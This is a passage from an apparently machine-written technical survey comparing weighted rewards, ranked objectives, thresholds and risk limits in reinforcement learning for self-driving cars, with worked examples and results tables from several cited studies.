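At w = 1, the particle accelerates for 9.5 time units and brakes for 9.5. At w = 0.5, it accelerates for 5.5, coasts for 11 and brakes for 5.5. The trip then takes 15% longer but uses 42% less fuel.

The agent followed this pattern only in part. As the weight on time increased, it arrived sooner and generally used more fuel, as it should. But a tester who checked only this trend would have missed two faults. When fuel mattered more, the agent saved fuel by accelerating gently instead of coasting. At w = 0, where the best plan is not to move, it kept accelerating slightly, wasting fuel without ever reaching the goal.

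Policies with nearly the same total cost can also behave differently. For the lorry on an empty road, Pathare and colleagues calculate that the cheapest constant speed is 24 metres per second, at €3.68 per trip. Their best learned policies cost €3.74, less than 2% more, but average only about 21 metres per second, because the cost barely changes near the best speed. A similar error in the distance left to a cyclist could be dangerous.

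The best possible policy for city driving isn't known, but a tester can still check a trained policy without retraining it. The tester gives the network one set of reward weights and scores its driving by them, then gives it different weights and scores the new driving by the original ones. If the new driving scores higher by more than chance would explain, the policy hasn't learned the best behaviour for the original weights.

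The other check uses a simple property of weighted sums. Let V₁ be the total for one reward component under the best policy at weight w₁, V₂ the same total under the best policy at w₂, and U₁ and U₂ the totals for everything else. Because each policy is best at its own weight,

w₁·V₁ + U₁ ≥ w₁·V₂ + U₂

w₂·V₂ + U₂ ≥ w₂·V₁ + U₁

Adding the two lines gives (w₂ − w₁)·(V₂ − V₁) ≥ 0, so raising a component's weight can never lower its total under the best policy. If a higher collision weight leads to a larger unweighted collision penalty in total in the same traffic, training has failed somewhere. The rule applies to the reward component itself, so a fall in the success rate, like the one Lee and Kong saw, doesn't break it. Testers should record every component's total so that they can apply the rule.

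Neither check can replace training some policies at fixed weights. The engineers should train several seeds at the designed weights, at each end of the range, and on either side of each flip the sweep found. Everything else has to match, including the network, the available actions, the amount of training and the traffic. In Distelzweig and colleagues' work, the fixed-weight policies choose acceleration and steering angle, while the weight-conditioned policy chooses how quickly acceleration changes. A difference between them could therefore come from the controls alone.

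When copies of one policy drive every car, a weight-conditioned policy trains among drivers with many different weights, while a fixed-weight policy would train among drivers exactly like itself. This difference in traffic is easy to overlook when comparing the two policies. Engineers can make the comparison fair by training the fixed-weight cars in the same mixed traffic.

The tester then runs the fixed-weight and weight-conditioned policies through the same conflict scenes and counts how often they choose differently. Two fixed-weight policies trained with different seeds will also disagree in some scenes, and their disagreement rate is the baseline. If fixed-weight policies disagree with one another in 6% of scenes and with the weight-conditioned policy in 7%, the sweep is probably a fair guide. If they disagree with the weight-conditioned policy in 20%, the engineers can still use the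 sweep to decide where to look, but they should measure the flip rates and the nearest flip on policies trained at fixed weights.

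## Replacing weights with ranked objectives or limits

A weighted sum keeps the intended order of priorities only while its weights stay in the right range. An engineer can instead give the learning algorithm the order itself, or a level of risk that the car must stay below. Both approaches still require a value judgement, but the engineer makes it by setting a different number, such as the largest difference in safety that counts as a tie.

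### Ranking the objectives

In *lexicographic reinforcement learning*, the agent estimates separately, for each objective, how well the rest of the trip will go after each possible action. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes how an agent can use these estimates to choose an action. The agent finds the best action for the top objective and discards every action whose estimate is lower by more than a small tolerance, called the *slack*. From the remaining actions, it keeps those within the slack of the best for the second objective, and so on down the list. If several actions remain at the end, it picks one at random.

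The agent has to learn its lower-ranked objectives under the same safety filter. When it estimates progress, it assumes that its next action will be the one that makes the most progress among those that pass the filter. Otherwise its estimates would include progress from manoeuvres that the filter blocks.

Designers now make the value judgement when they set the slack. At the busy crossing from earlier sections, crawling causes no conflicts per 1,000 passes, slowing down causes 1, late braking 3 and keeping speed 5, and each policy is quicker than the one before. If the designers rank conflicts first and delay second, the car crawls with any slack below 1, slows down once the slack reaches 1, brakes late at 3 and keeps its speed at 5. The slack has flip points, just as the weight did. But it is measured in conflicts, which people can discuss, and it can select late braking, which no weight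 can.

A slack is relative to the best option available, so losing an option that the car wasn't using can increase conflicts. With a slack of 2, the car slows down, which causes 1 conflict. Suppose it can no longer crawl, perhaps because a lorry is close behind. Slowing down is now the best option, so the car may accept up to 3 conflicts, and it brakes late, which causes 3.

Skalse and colleagues prove that their method converges to a policy that follows the strict order. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and training that keeps trying every action in every state. It also requires a slack smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions. Taken literally, that condition rules out ties, and without ties the first objective would decide everything, so the condition presumably covers only nonzero gaps. Designers usually can't know the smallest such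 gap in advance.

For a slack τ of any size, there is a looser guarantee. The agent's total on the first objective ends up at most

τ / (1 − γ)

below the best possible total, where γ is the discount factor. If a collision scores −1 and γ is 0.99, a slack of 0.0001 could raise the discounted collision risk by one percentage point. The same limit applies to the second objective, but the proof covers nothing below that.

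Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this kind of filter on a simulated junction between a major and a minor road. Their agent first ruled out impossible lane changes, then considered safety, then traffic rules, and finally comfort and speed. The safety reward was −1 if the agent collided or was less than three seconds from a collision with the gap still closing. They compared this agent over 1,000 random episodes with one trained on a weighted sum of the same rewards.

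| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Failures to reach the turning lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked objectives | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked objectives, with a separate safety estimate for each nearby vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Comparing the first two rows is fairer, because the third agent also has a different network. Even in that comparison, the ranked agent had less to learn, since fixed rules handled its lane-change check and its comfort objective. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights for the weighted-sum agent without much improvement, but they concede that good weights might exist.

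The researchers set the safety slack to 0.2 during training and then adjusted it by hand before testing. A slack of 0.2 is large when a collision scores −1. At γ = 0.99, the guarantee would allow a loss equal to 20 collisions, which is too weak to be useful. The ranking performed well in this test, but the slack, which determined how strictly the ranking applied, was chosen by the same trial and error that critics object to in weights.

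### Thresholds and their repairs

A threshold is an absolute level that counts as good enough. Once an objective reaches its threshold, further gains don't count, and the agent chooses by the next objective. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use a journey to show how a threshold differs from a slack. A traveller with a slack wants to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible time, while a traveller with a threshold wants to arrive within 30 minutes.

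Thresholds are easy to explain, but the standard way of learning with them often fails. This method, *thresholded lexicographic Q-learning*, dates from 1998. At each step, it applies the threshold to the agent's estimate of future reward, which leaves out whatever has already happened. If a car may spend at most ten seconds of a trip too close to cyclists, an agent that has already used nine will still plan as if it had all ten left.

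Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a small maze. The agent's first objective is to reach a goal, which earns a reward R, and its second is to avoid bad squares. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad square, while a clean detour takes four. Discounting lowers the reward's value the further the agent is from the goal. If the threshold is R, only the final step can meet it, so the agent concentrates on the goal and ignores the bad squares. If the threshold is low enough to allow the detour, it also allows turning back, so the agent may wander for ever.

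Replacing the threshold with a slack doesn't help. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9R at the start and the detour 0.729R, so the slack must be at least 0.171R to allow the detour. One step from the goal, finishing is worth R and waiting for one step is worth 0.9R, so the slack must be below 0.1R to make the agent finish. No value satisfies both conditions, and Tercan and Prabhu show that this is true for any discount factor above about 0.62. Driving agents normally use factors much closer to 1.

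The original method is also sensitive to errors in the network's value estimates. Li and Czarnecki calculate how accurate the network must be for a safe action to keep its correct value. With a threshold of −0.2 and γ = 0.99, an error of just over 0.002 is enough to introduce a bias.

Tercan and Prabhu propose several repairs. The most general one drops the step-by-step estimates and adjusts the policy directly. For each objective, the algorithm calculates which change to the network would improve it fastest. It then takes the change for the highest-ranked objective still below its threshold and modifies it until it no longer conflicts with the changes that would improve higher-ranked objectives. The setting Δ controls how cautious this correction is.

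In a maze where the first objective was to avoid bad squares, 7 of 10 seeds produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In a maze where the first objective was to reach the goal, only 4 of 10 did. The older method could not solve these problems at all, so this is progress, but a method that fails with most seeds in a small maze is far from being able to drive a car. In a harder task with six objectives, the result also depended heavily on Δ. The proof that higher-ranked objectives don't get worse assumes smooth, concave functions, and the return of a neural-network policy generally isn't concave.

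A second repair, for two objectives, corrects the agent's overly optimistic estimates of the first objective. It calculates them as if the agent's next action will be the acceptable one that scores best on the second objective. The estimates can then oscillate around the threshold. A buffer can stop the oscillation from affecting the agent's behaviour, but the final policy depends on where training started.

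The third repair adds the remaining allowance to the agent's state. Tercan and Prabhu describe a driver with a fixed budget for motorway tolls. If the state includes the money left, a single reward can rank finished trips exactly as the thresholds would. A trip within budget receives a reward equal to the pleasure of its destination, and any trip over budget receives a reward below zero. A car could similarly track how much of its allowed time too close to cyclists remains.

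This ranking covers only finished trips, so an agent that maximises its average score may still risk overspending. Suppose a modest city scores 5 and is always within budget, while a better one scores 10 but has a 10% chance of breaking the budget, which scores −1. The better city averages 8.9, so the agent chooses it. To prevent this, the designers would have to increase the penalty for overspending, which means choosing a weight again.

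### Limits and the weights inside them

Constrained reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep expected harm, such as the risk of a collision, within a limit. Designers choose an acceptable level of harm without having to say how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one conflict.

The training software usually works out that exchange rate for them. The standard method maximises

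reward − λ · (cost − limit)

and adjusts λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, as it goes. While the cost exceeds the limit, λ rises, and when the cost falls below it, λ falls, though never below zero. For any given λ, the term λ · limit is a constant, so the policy is maximising reward − λ · cost. This is a weighted sum, with λ as the safety weight.

Suppose the designers of the crossing car set a limit of 3 conflicts per 1,000 passes. Training starts with λ = 0, and the car keeps its speed, which causes 5 conflicts. If each update changes λ by a tenth of the difference between the number of conflicts and the limit, λ rises by 0.2 at a time. When λ passes 1, slowing down becomes the best policy. Slowing down causes 1 conflict, so λ falls. Once λ is below 1, the car keeps its speed again.

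Training has therefore driven the weight to a flip point, where even a slight change can switch which policy is best. If the car spends half its time on each policy, it averages 3 conflicts and meets the limit. But if engineers deploy the policy from the last update, they will get either 5 conflicts or 1. They will never get late braking, which meets the limit exactly, because no value of λ makes it the best policy. A limit of 1 avoids this problem because slowing down meets it, and λ can settle anywhere between 1 and 5.

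The second family of algorithms in Skalse and colleagues' paper similarly improves each lower objective on the condition that the higher ones don't fall by more than a small amount, and enforces the condition with multipliers. At each update, it adds up the objectives, weighted by coefficients it has calculated during training. Engineers who use such methods should record the final multipliers, because these show the exchange rate between objectives that the stated limit or order produced.

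### A limit on ethical risk

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) applied a limit of this kind to their driving agent. They trained it on 1,300 scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo in American cities and tested it on 75 others. The cost combines Geisslinger's three risk principles in the "ethical" mode and includes only risk to the car itself in the "selfish" mode. The reward still includes the collision penalties discussed earlier.

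They tested three limits on the cost and compared the results with those of agents whose reward included the same cost as a fixed penalty, and with those of an agent with no risk term. Risk is again collision probability times harm.

| Agent | Limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | – | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish cost as a fixed penalty | – | 0.040 | 0.164 |
| Ethical cost as a fixed penalty | – | 0.045 | 0.158 |
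| Selfish cost with a limit | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Selfish cost with a limit | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Selfish cost with a limit | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical cost with a limit | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Ethical cost with a limit | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Ethical cost with a limit | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

In the ethical mode, each tighter limit reduced the risk to others. Li and Okhrin report the same pattern for the selfish mode, but in their figures the risk to others rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099. They also conclude that protecting others makes the car itself safer. This held at the two tighter limits, but at the limit of 1.0 the car was at lower risk in the selfish mode. The standard deviations are often about as large as the averages, so the smaller differences may mean little.

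The agents trained with limits mostly did better than those with a fixed penalty. In principle, a fixed penalty equal to the final multiplier would have the same best policies. The comparison is therefore evidence that adjusting the weight during training works better than the one fixed weight tested, but another fixed weight might have done as well.

Setting a limit also doesn't ensure that the agent meets it. Li and Okhrin tested one version of their agent without memory of earlier moments and another without a feature that replays rare, risky experiences more often during training. With a limit of 1.0, only the full agent converged to a policy within the limit. With a limit of 0.6, the ethical agent's risk to others was 0.213 without memory and 0.165 without the replay feature, compared with 0.071 for the full version.

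In one test scene, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with congested oncoming traffic. The agent with no risk term and the two reduced versions squeezed past the cyclist, while the full agent stayed behind. A priority for cyclists should govern everyday choices like this one, but this is a single scene, and the cost function gives cyclists no special weight.

Li and Okhrin varied only the limit and kept the weight of each of the three principles in the cost at 3.33, so their study doesn't test whether the agent's way of dividing risk between people depends on those weights. Mixing the principles also makes the limit hard to interpret. Because the maximin term ignores probability, a limit of 0.6 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of injury, and a pedestrian couldn't agree to it any more than to a collision weight of 15.

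### How far ahead the limit applies

Geisslinger's planner applies a fixed risk limit, the *maximum acceptable risk*, to each planned trajectory, so what the limit allows depends on how far ahead the planner looks.

Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁷, on a scale where 1 means certain harm of the worst kind, and the car is behind a tractor on a country road. Overtaking takes eight seconds and carries a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁷, nearly all of it in the last four seconds, when a car could come round the bend. A planner that looks eight seconds ahead calculates that overtaking exceeds the limit, so the car stays behind the tractor. If the planner looks only two seconds ahead, as Geisslinger's does, the car pulls out, because the start of the manoeuvre is well within the limit. By the time the danger is less than two seconds away, the car is alongside the tractor, and dropping back may also exceed the limit.

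The horizon also affects the risk over a whole drive. If the planner limits the total risk along each trajectory to 10⁻⁷, a car that always drives at the limit can take a risk of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ an hour with a two-second horizon, but only a quarter of that with an eight-second horizon. A limit per trajectory therefore means little without its horizon, and a limit per hour or per kilometre is easier to compare with human driving.

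Li and Okhrin's agent measures a plan's risk by its highest value at any moment, so a brief danger counts as much as a prolonged one. The agent also chooses the length of each plan, up to two seconds. A short plan can leave out a danger that a longer one would include, which could lower the measured risk without making the driving safer. Short plans collect less reward, which discourages this, but a tester should still check the plan lengths the agent chooses.

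### Rulebooks and partial orders

A *rulebook* arranges driving rules in a graph that shows which rules override others, and scores how badly a trajectory breaks each rule. The ranking can be a *partial order*, which leaves some pairs of rules unranked. For example, designers might put human safety above traffic law and traffic law above comfort, but not rank passengers against cyclists.

Reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward, so engineers often turn the graph back into weights. Abouelazm and colleagues did this in the 2025 reward described earlier. They put traffic rules above progress and risk, which share a level, followed by lane position and speed, and then comfort. With the components on a common scale, the weight at level i is

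βⁱ⁻¹

and with β = 0.25, progress and risk get 1, lane position and speed 0.25, and comfort 0.0625. Traffic rules also get 1, so the rank above progress has no effect on their weight.

The value judgement now lies in the choice of β. Within a single step, a full comfort penalty can't outweigh a full penalty for lane position. But penalties add up over time, and five steps (half a second) of the worst possible ride outweigh one step of the worst lane position. The reward therefore trades objectives off at ratios of four to one, although the graph it is made from puts them in strict order.

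*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, keeps the objectives in order during both training and driving. It shares its main title with the work of Shakerinava and colleagues. Its agent, Pr-IQN, ranks safety first, then the risk of near misses, lane keeping, progress and comfort. For each objective, the agent's network estimates the full range of outcomes an action could have, from worst to best.

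Pr-IQN puts these estimates on a common scale and builds an ideal outcome range from the best value any action achieves at each level of luck. It then scores each action by how close it comes to this ideal. Pr-IQN compares scores on the highest-ranked objective first and moves to the next objective only when two scores differ by no more than a tolerance ε. The agent picks at random from the actions that remain at the end.

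The researchers trained each agent with three seeds on junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator, and tested it on three unfamiliar junctions. The table lists the results for light, medium and heavy traffic, in that order.

| Agent | Success (%) | Collision (%) | Off road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.7 / 51.3 / 43.4 | 24.8 / 47.2 / 53.8 | 1.3 / 1.4 / 2.6 |
| Weighted sum, larger network | 70.4 / 53.2 / 49.8 | 27.2 / 45.1 / 48.5 | 2.3 / 1.6 / 1.5 |
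| Separate estimates, averaged | 59.4 / 37.4 / 39.1 | 40.3 / 61.7 / 60.4 | 0.2 / 0.8 / 0.4 |
| Pr-IQN, ε = 0.4 | 76.3 / 58.0 / 45.5 | 21.7 / 40.3 / 51.2 | 1.8 / 1.6 / 3.2 |
| Pr-IQN, ε = 0.2 | 81.6 / 67.9 / 63.7 | 17.5 / 31.4 / 35.3 | 1.0 / 0.5 / 0.7 |
| Pr-IQN, ε = 0.2, order applied only when driving | 81.6 / 64.6 / 61.2 | 13.6 / 27.7 / 33.5 | 2.2 / 3.2 / 1.3 |

Ranking the objectives clearly helped with the smaller tolerance. The weighted-sum agents used only one set of weights, taken from the group's 2025 paper, so better weights might have narrowed the gap. Even the best Pr-IQN agents crashed on about a third of their trips in heavy traffic. A strict ranking can still lead to unsafe choices if the learned estimates it relies on are wrong.

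The choice of tolerance affected performance about as much as the choice of method. In heavy traffic, ε = 0.4 gave a success rate of 45.5%, lower than that of the larger weighted-sum network, while ε = 0.2 gave 63.7%. The Pr-IQN researchers tested only these two values, so they may not have found the best one or the point at which a smaller tolerance starts to worsen performance.

They chose the agent in the fifth row as the best because of its success rate. The agent in the last row had fewer collisions and a slightly lower total of collisions and off-road trips, so by the stated order it should have come first. In medium and heavy traffic, it also left about 4% of its trips unfinished without crashing or leaving the road, presumably because it ran out of time. The differences in the combined total are small enough to be chance, but anyone who ranks safety first should also do so when ranking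 the trained agents.

The researchers also tried a partial order, with risk and lane keeping unranked against each other. When they used this order in training, success in heavy traffic was 64.2%, about the same as with a full ranking, but it fell to 50.3% when they used the order only for driving. Partial orders are attractive for ethical purposes because designers needn't invent a ranking they can't defend. The car still has to act, though, and if neither option beats the other, Pr-IQN may choose at random.

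### The car that never moves

The main objection to strict priority, raised in the first section, is that the car would never pull away from the kerb. Strict priority could also make a moving car stop. The Pr-IQN paper gives the example of an agent that gives up significant progress for a negligible gain in clearance and ends up stationary.

Skalse and colleagues saw something similar in a grid with a goal and some unsafe squares, where each step had a one-in-ten chance of going in a random direction. The agent that filtered its actions by rank was the safest tested but earned no reward, apparently because it learned that the best way to avoid unsafe squares was not to try for the goal. Their other ranked agents, which used multipliers, were about as safe as several competing methods and earned the most reward.

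Weighted sums can also make a car freeze. At one stage of training, Li and Czarnecki's weighted-sum agent stopped abruptly in the middle of the road and waited for all the traffic to clear. Rulebooks often rank progress last, but Abouelazm and colleagues moved it up their hierarchy, partly because they feared that an agent with so little weight on progress would learn never to move. An engineer can get a frozen weighted-sum agent moving by changing the weights, but under a truly strict order, staying still is the correct behavior.

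Defenders of ranked objectives reply that negligible differences need not count, and that a slack, or tolerance, removes them. This works in principle, but the right size for the slack is hard to find. Suppose the riskiest tenth of a second in a trip adds 5 in ten million to the chance of hitting someone. The slack must be at least that large, or the car will stop just before that moment and stay there. But the same slack applies to each of the 600 decisions in a one-minute trip, so the total added risk could reach 3 in ten thousand. Designers could allow more slack at junctions than on open roads, but then they would have to justify many numbers instead of one.

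Estimation errors also set a lower limit on the slack. If the network's errors in estimating safety are larger than the slack, they will largely determine what the car does, and progress and comfort will hardly matter. A slack of a few in ten million is far smaller than the errors of any network described here. Engineers therefore have to choose a slack large enough for their network's errors, which may be much larger than any loss of safety they would call negligible.

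Another problem is that Pr-IQN's tolerance has no physical unit, because the agent rescales its estimates before comparing them. If it rescales them separately in each scene, a tolerance of 0.2 will correspond to a large difference in risk at a dangerous junction and a tiny one on an empty road. A tiny difference on the empty road could then exceed the tolerance, and the car would again give up progress for almost no reduction in risk.

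Allowing slack also concedes part of the argument, because it accepts that some loss of safety is worth the trip, which strict priority rules out. The remaining disagreement is about how much loss to accept and whether to express it as a slack, a limit or a weight.

### Whether a limit is easier to defend

A limit on harm is usually easier to explain than a weight if people understand its unit. Regulators and pedestrians would struggle to interpret β = 0.25 or ε = 0.2, but a regulator can compare "one injury per so many million kilometres" with the record of human drivers. The European expert group's requirement that automated cars do no more harm than conventional driving already has this form.

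Unlike fixed weights, limits can also adapt to different streets. With a fixed weight of 2.2, the car no longer slowed down on the quiet street, where fewer people cross. If the designers limit conflicts per pedestrian and train for each street separately, the multiplier will rise until the car slows down on both. A limit per pass would not achieve this, because keeping speed on the quiet street causes only 0.5 conflicts per 1,000 passes, which is within a limit of 1 per 1,000.

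An average limit can still allow unequal protection. If training covers both streets under a single limit, the car can use most of its allowance on one street as long as it is careful on the other. Similarly, the average risk across groups of people can be low while the risk to cyclists is high. Designers can instead set a separate limit for each group, each with its own multiplier, though Li and Okhrin's single cost doesn't allow this. Separate limits would fit the European group's view that no category of road user should face greater risk than before.

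Limits also give the car no reason to do better than the limit. Suppose the crossing car has a limit of 1 conflict, and a new policy with no conflicts has a delay of 4.1 seconds instead of 4. Under a pure constraint, the new policy would be rejected to save a tenth of a second. Most people who want pedestrians to come first would find that absurd. Keeping a moderate collision penalty in the reward, as Li and Okhrin do, gives the car a reason to improve further, but the designers then need both a limit and a weight.

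Testing a limit is simpler than testing a weight in one respect, because the tester compares one measured rate with one number and doesn't have to find scenes that reveal an exchange rate. But the rates that matter are very low, so the test needs as many collision-free runs as it did with weights. Testers should also vary the limit or slack as they would a weight. Li and Okhrin's largest limit is only 1.7 times their smallest, and the larger of the two tolerances for Pr-IQN is twice the smaller.

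### When no action meets the limit

A car may enter a situation where every option is too dangerous, for example when a child runs out between parked cars. How the car responds depends on the method.

| Method | Number that designers set | If nothing meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked objectives with a slack | Loss of safety that counts as a tie | This can't happen, because the safest action always qualifies |
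| Threshold | Level of safety that is good enough | The agent makes safety as high as it can and ignores lower objectives |
| Limit with a multiplier | Average cost | In training, the multiplier keeps rising; on the road, nothing changes |
| Maximum acceptable risk | Risk per planned trajectory | The planner picks the lowest-cost trajectory above the limit |
| Pr-IQN | Tolerance ε | At least one action always remains |

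In theory, the slack, the threshold and Pr-IQN all allow a sensible fallback, which is to take the safest action available. A multiplier provides no such fallback while the agent is driving. It shaped the policy during training, when the limit applied to an average over many situations, and it provides no special rule for a situation that is worse than average.

Training can also fail to meet a limit, or to improve the top-ranked objective at all. Skalse and colleagues tested their agents at a simulated junction in dense traffic, with avoiding collisions ranked first and reaching the destination second. None of the methods they tested learned to collide noticeably less often than an agent acting at random. The agents did learn to reach their destination more often, and the researchers call this failing gracefully, which is reasonable for a research algorithm. But a car that failed this way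 would make more progress as training continued while remaining as dangerous as a random driver, so developers need a rule that stops them from deploying it.

Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding constraints one at a time, in order of importance, until no policy can meet them all. They admit that when an attempt fails, it may be impossible to know whether no policy can meet the constraints or the agent only needs more training. A developer who stops training too early will loosen a constraint that the car could have met.

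Geisslinger's planner sets a maximum acceptable risk, but it still relies on weights in an emergency. In ordinary traffic, the limit rules out the most dangerous trajectories before the planner compares the rest. When every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner compares them all by the full weighted sum, including the hand-set weight on speed. Designers who adopt a limit to avoid arguing about weights therefore still have to defend the weights for the cases in which someone is most likely to get hurt.
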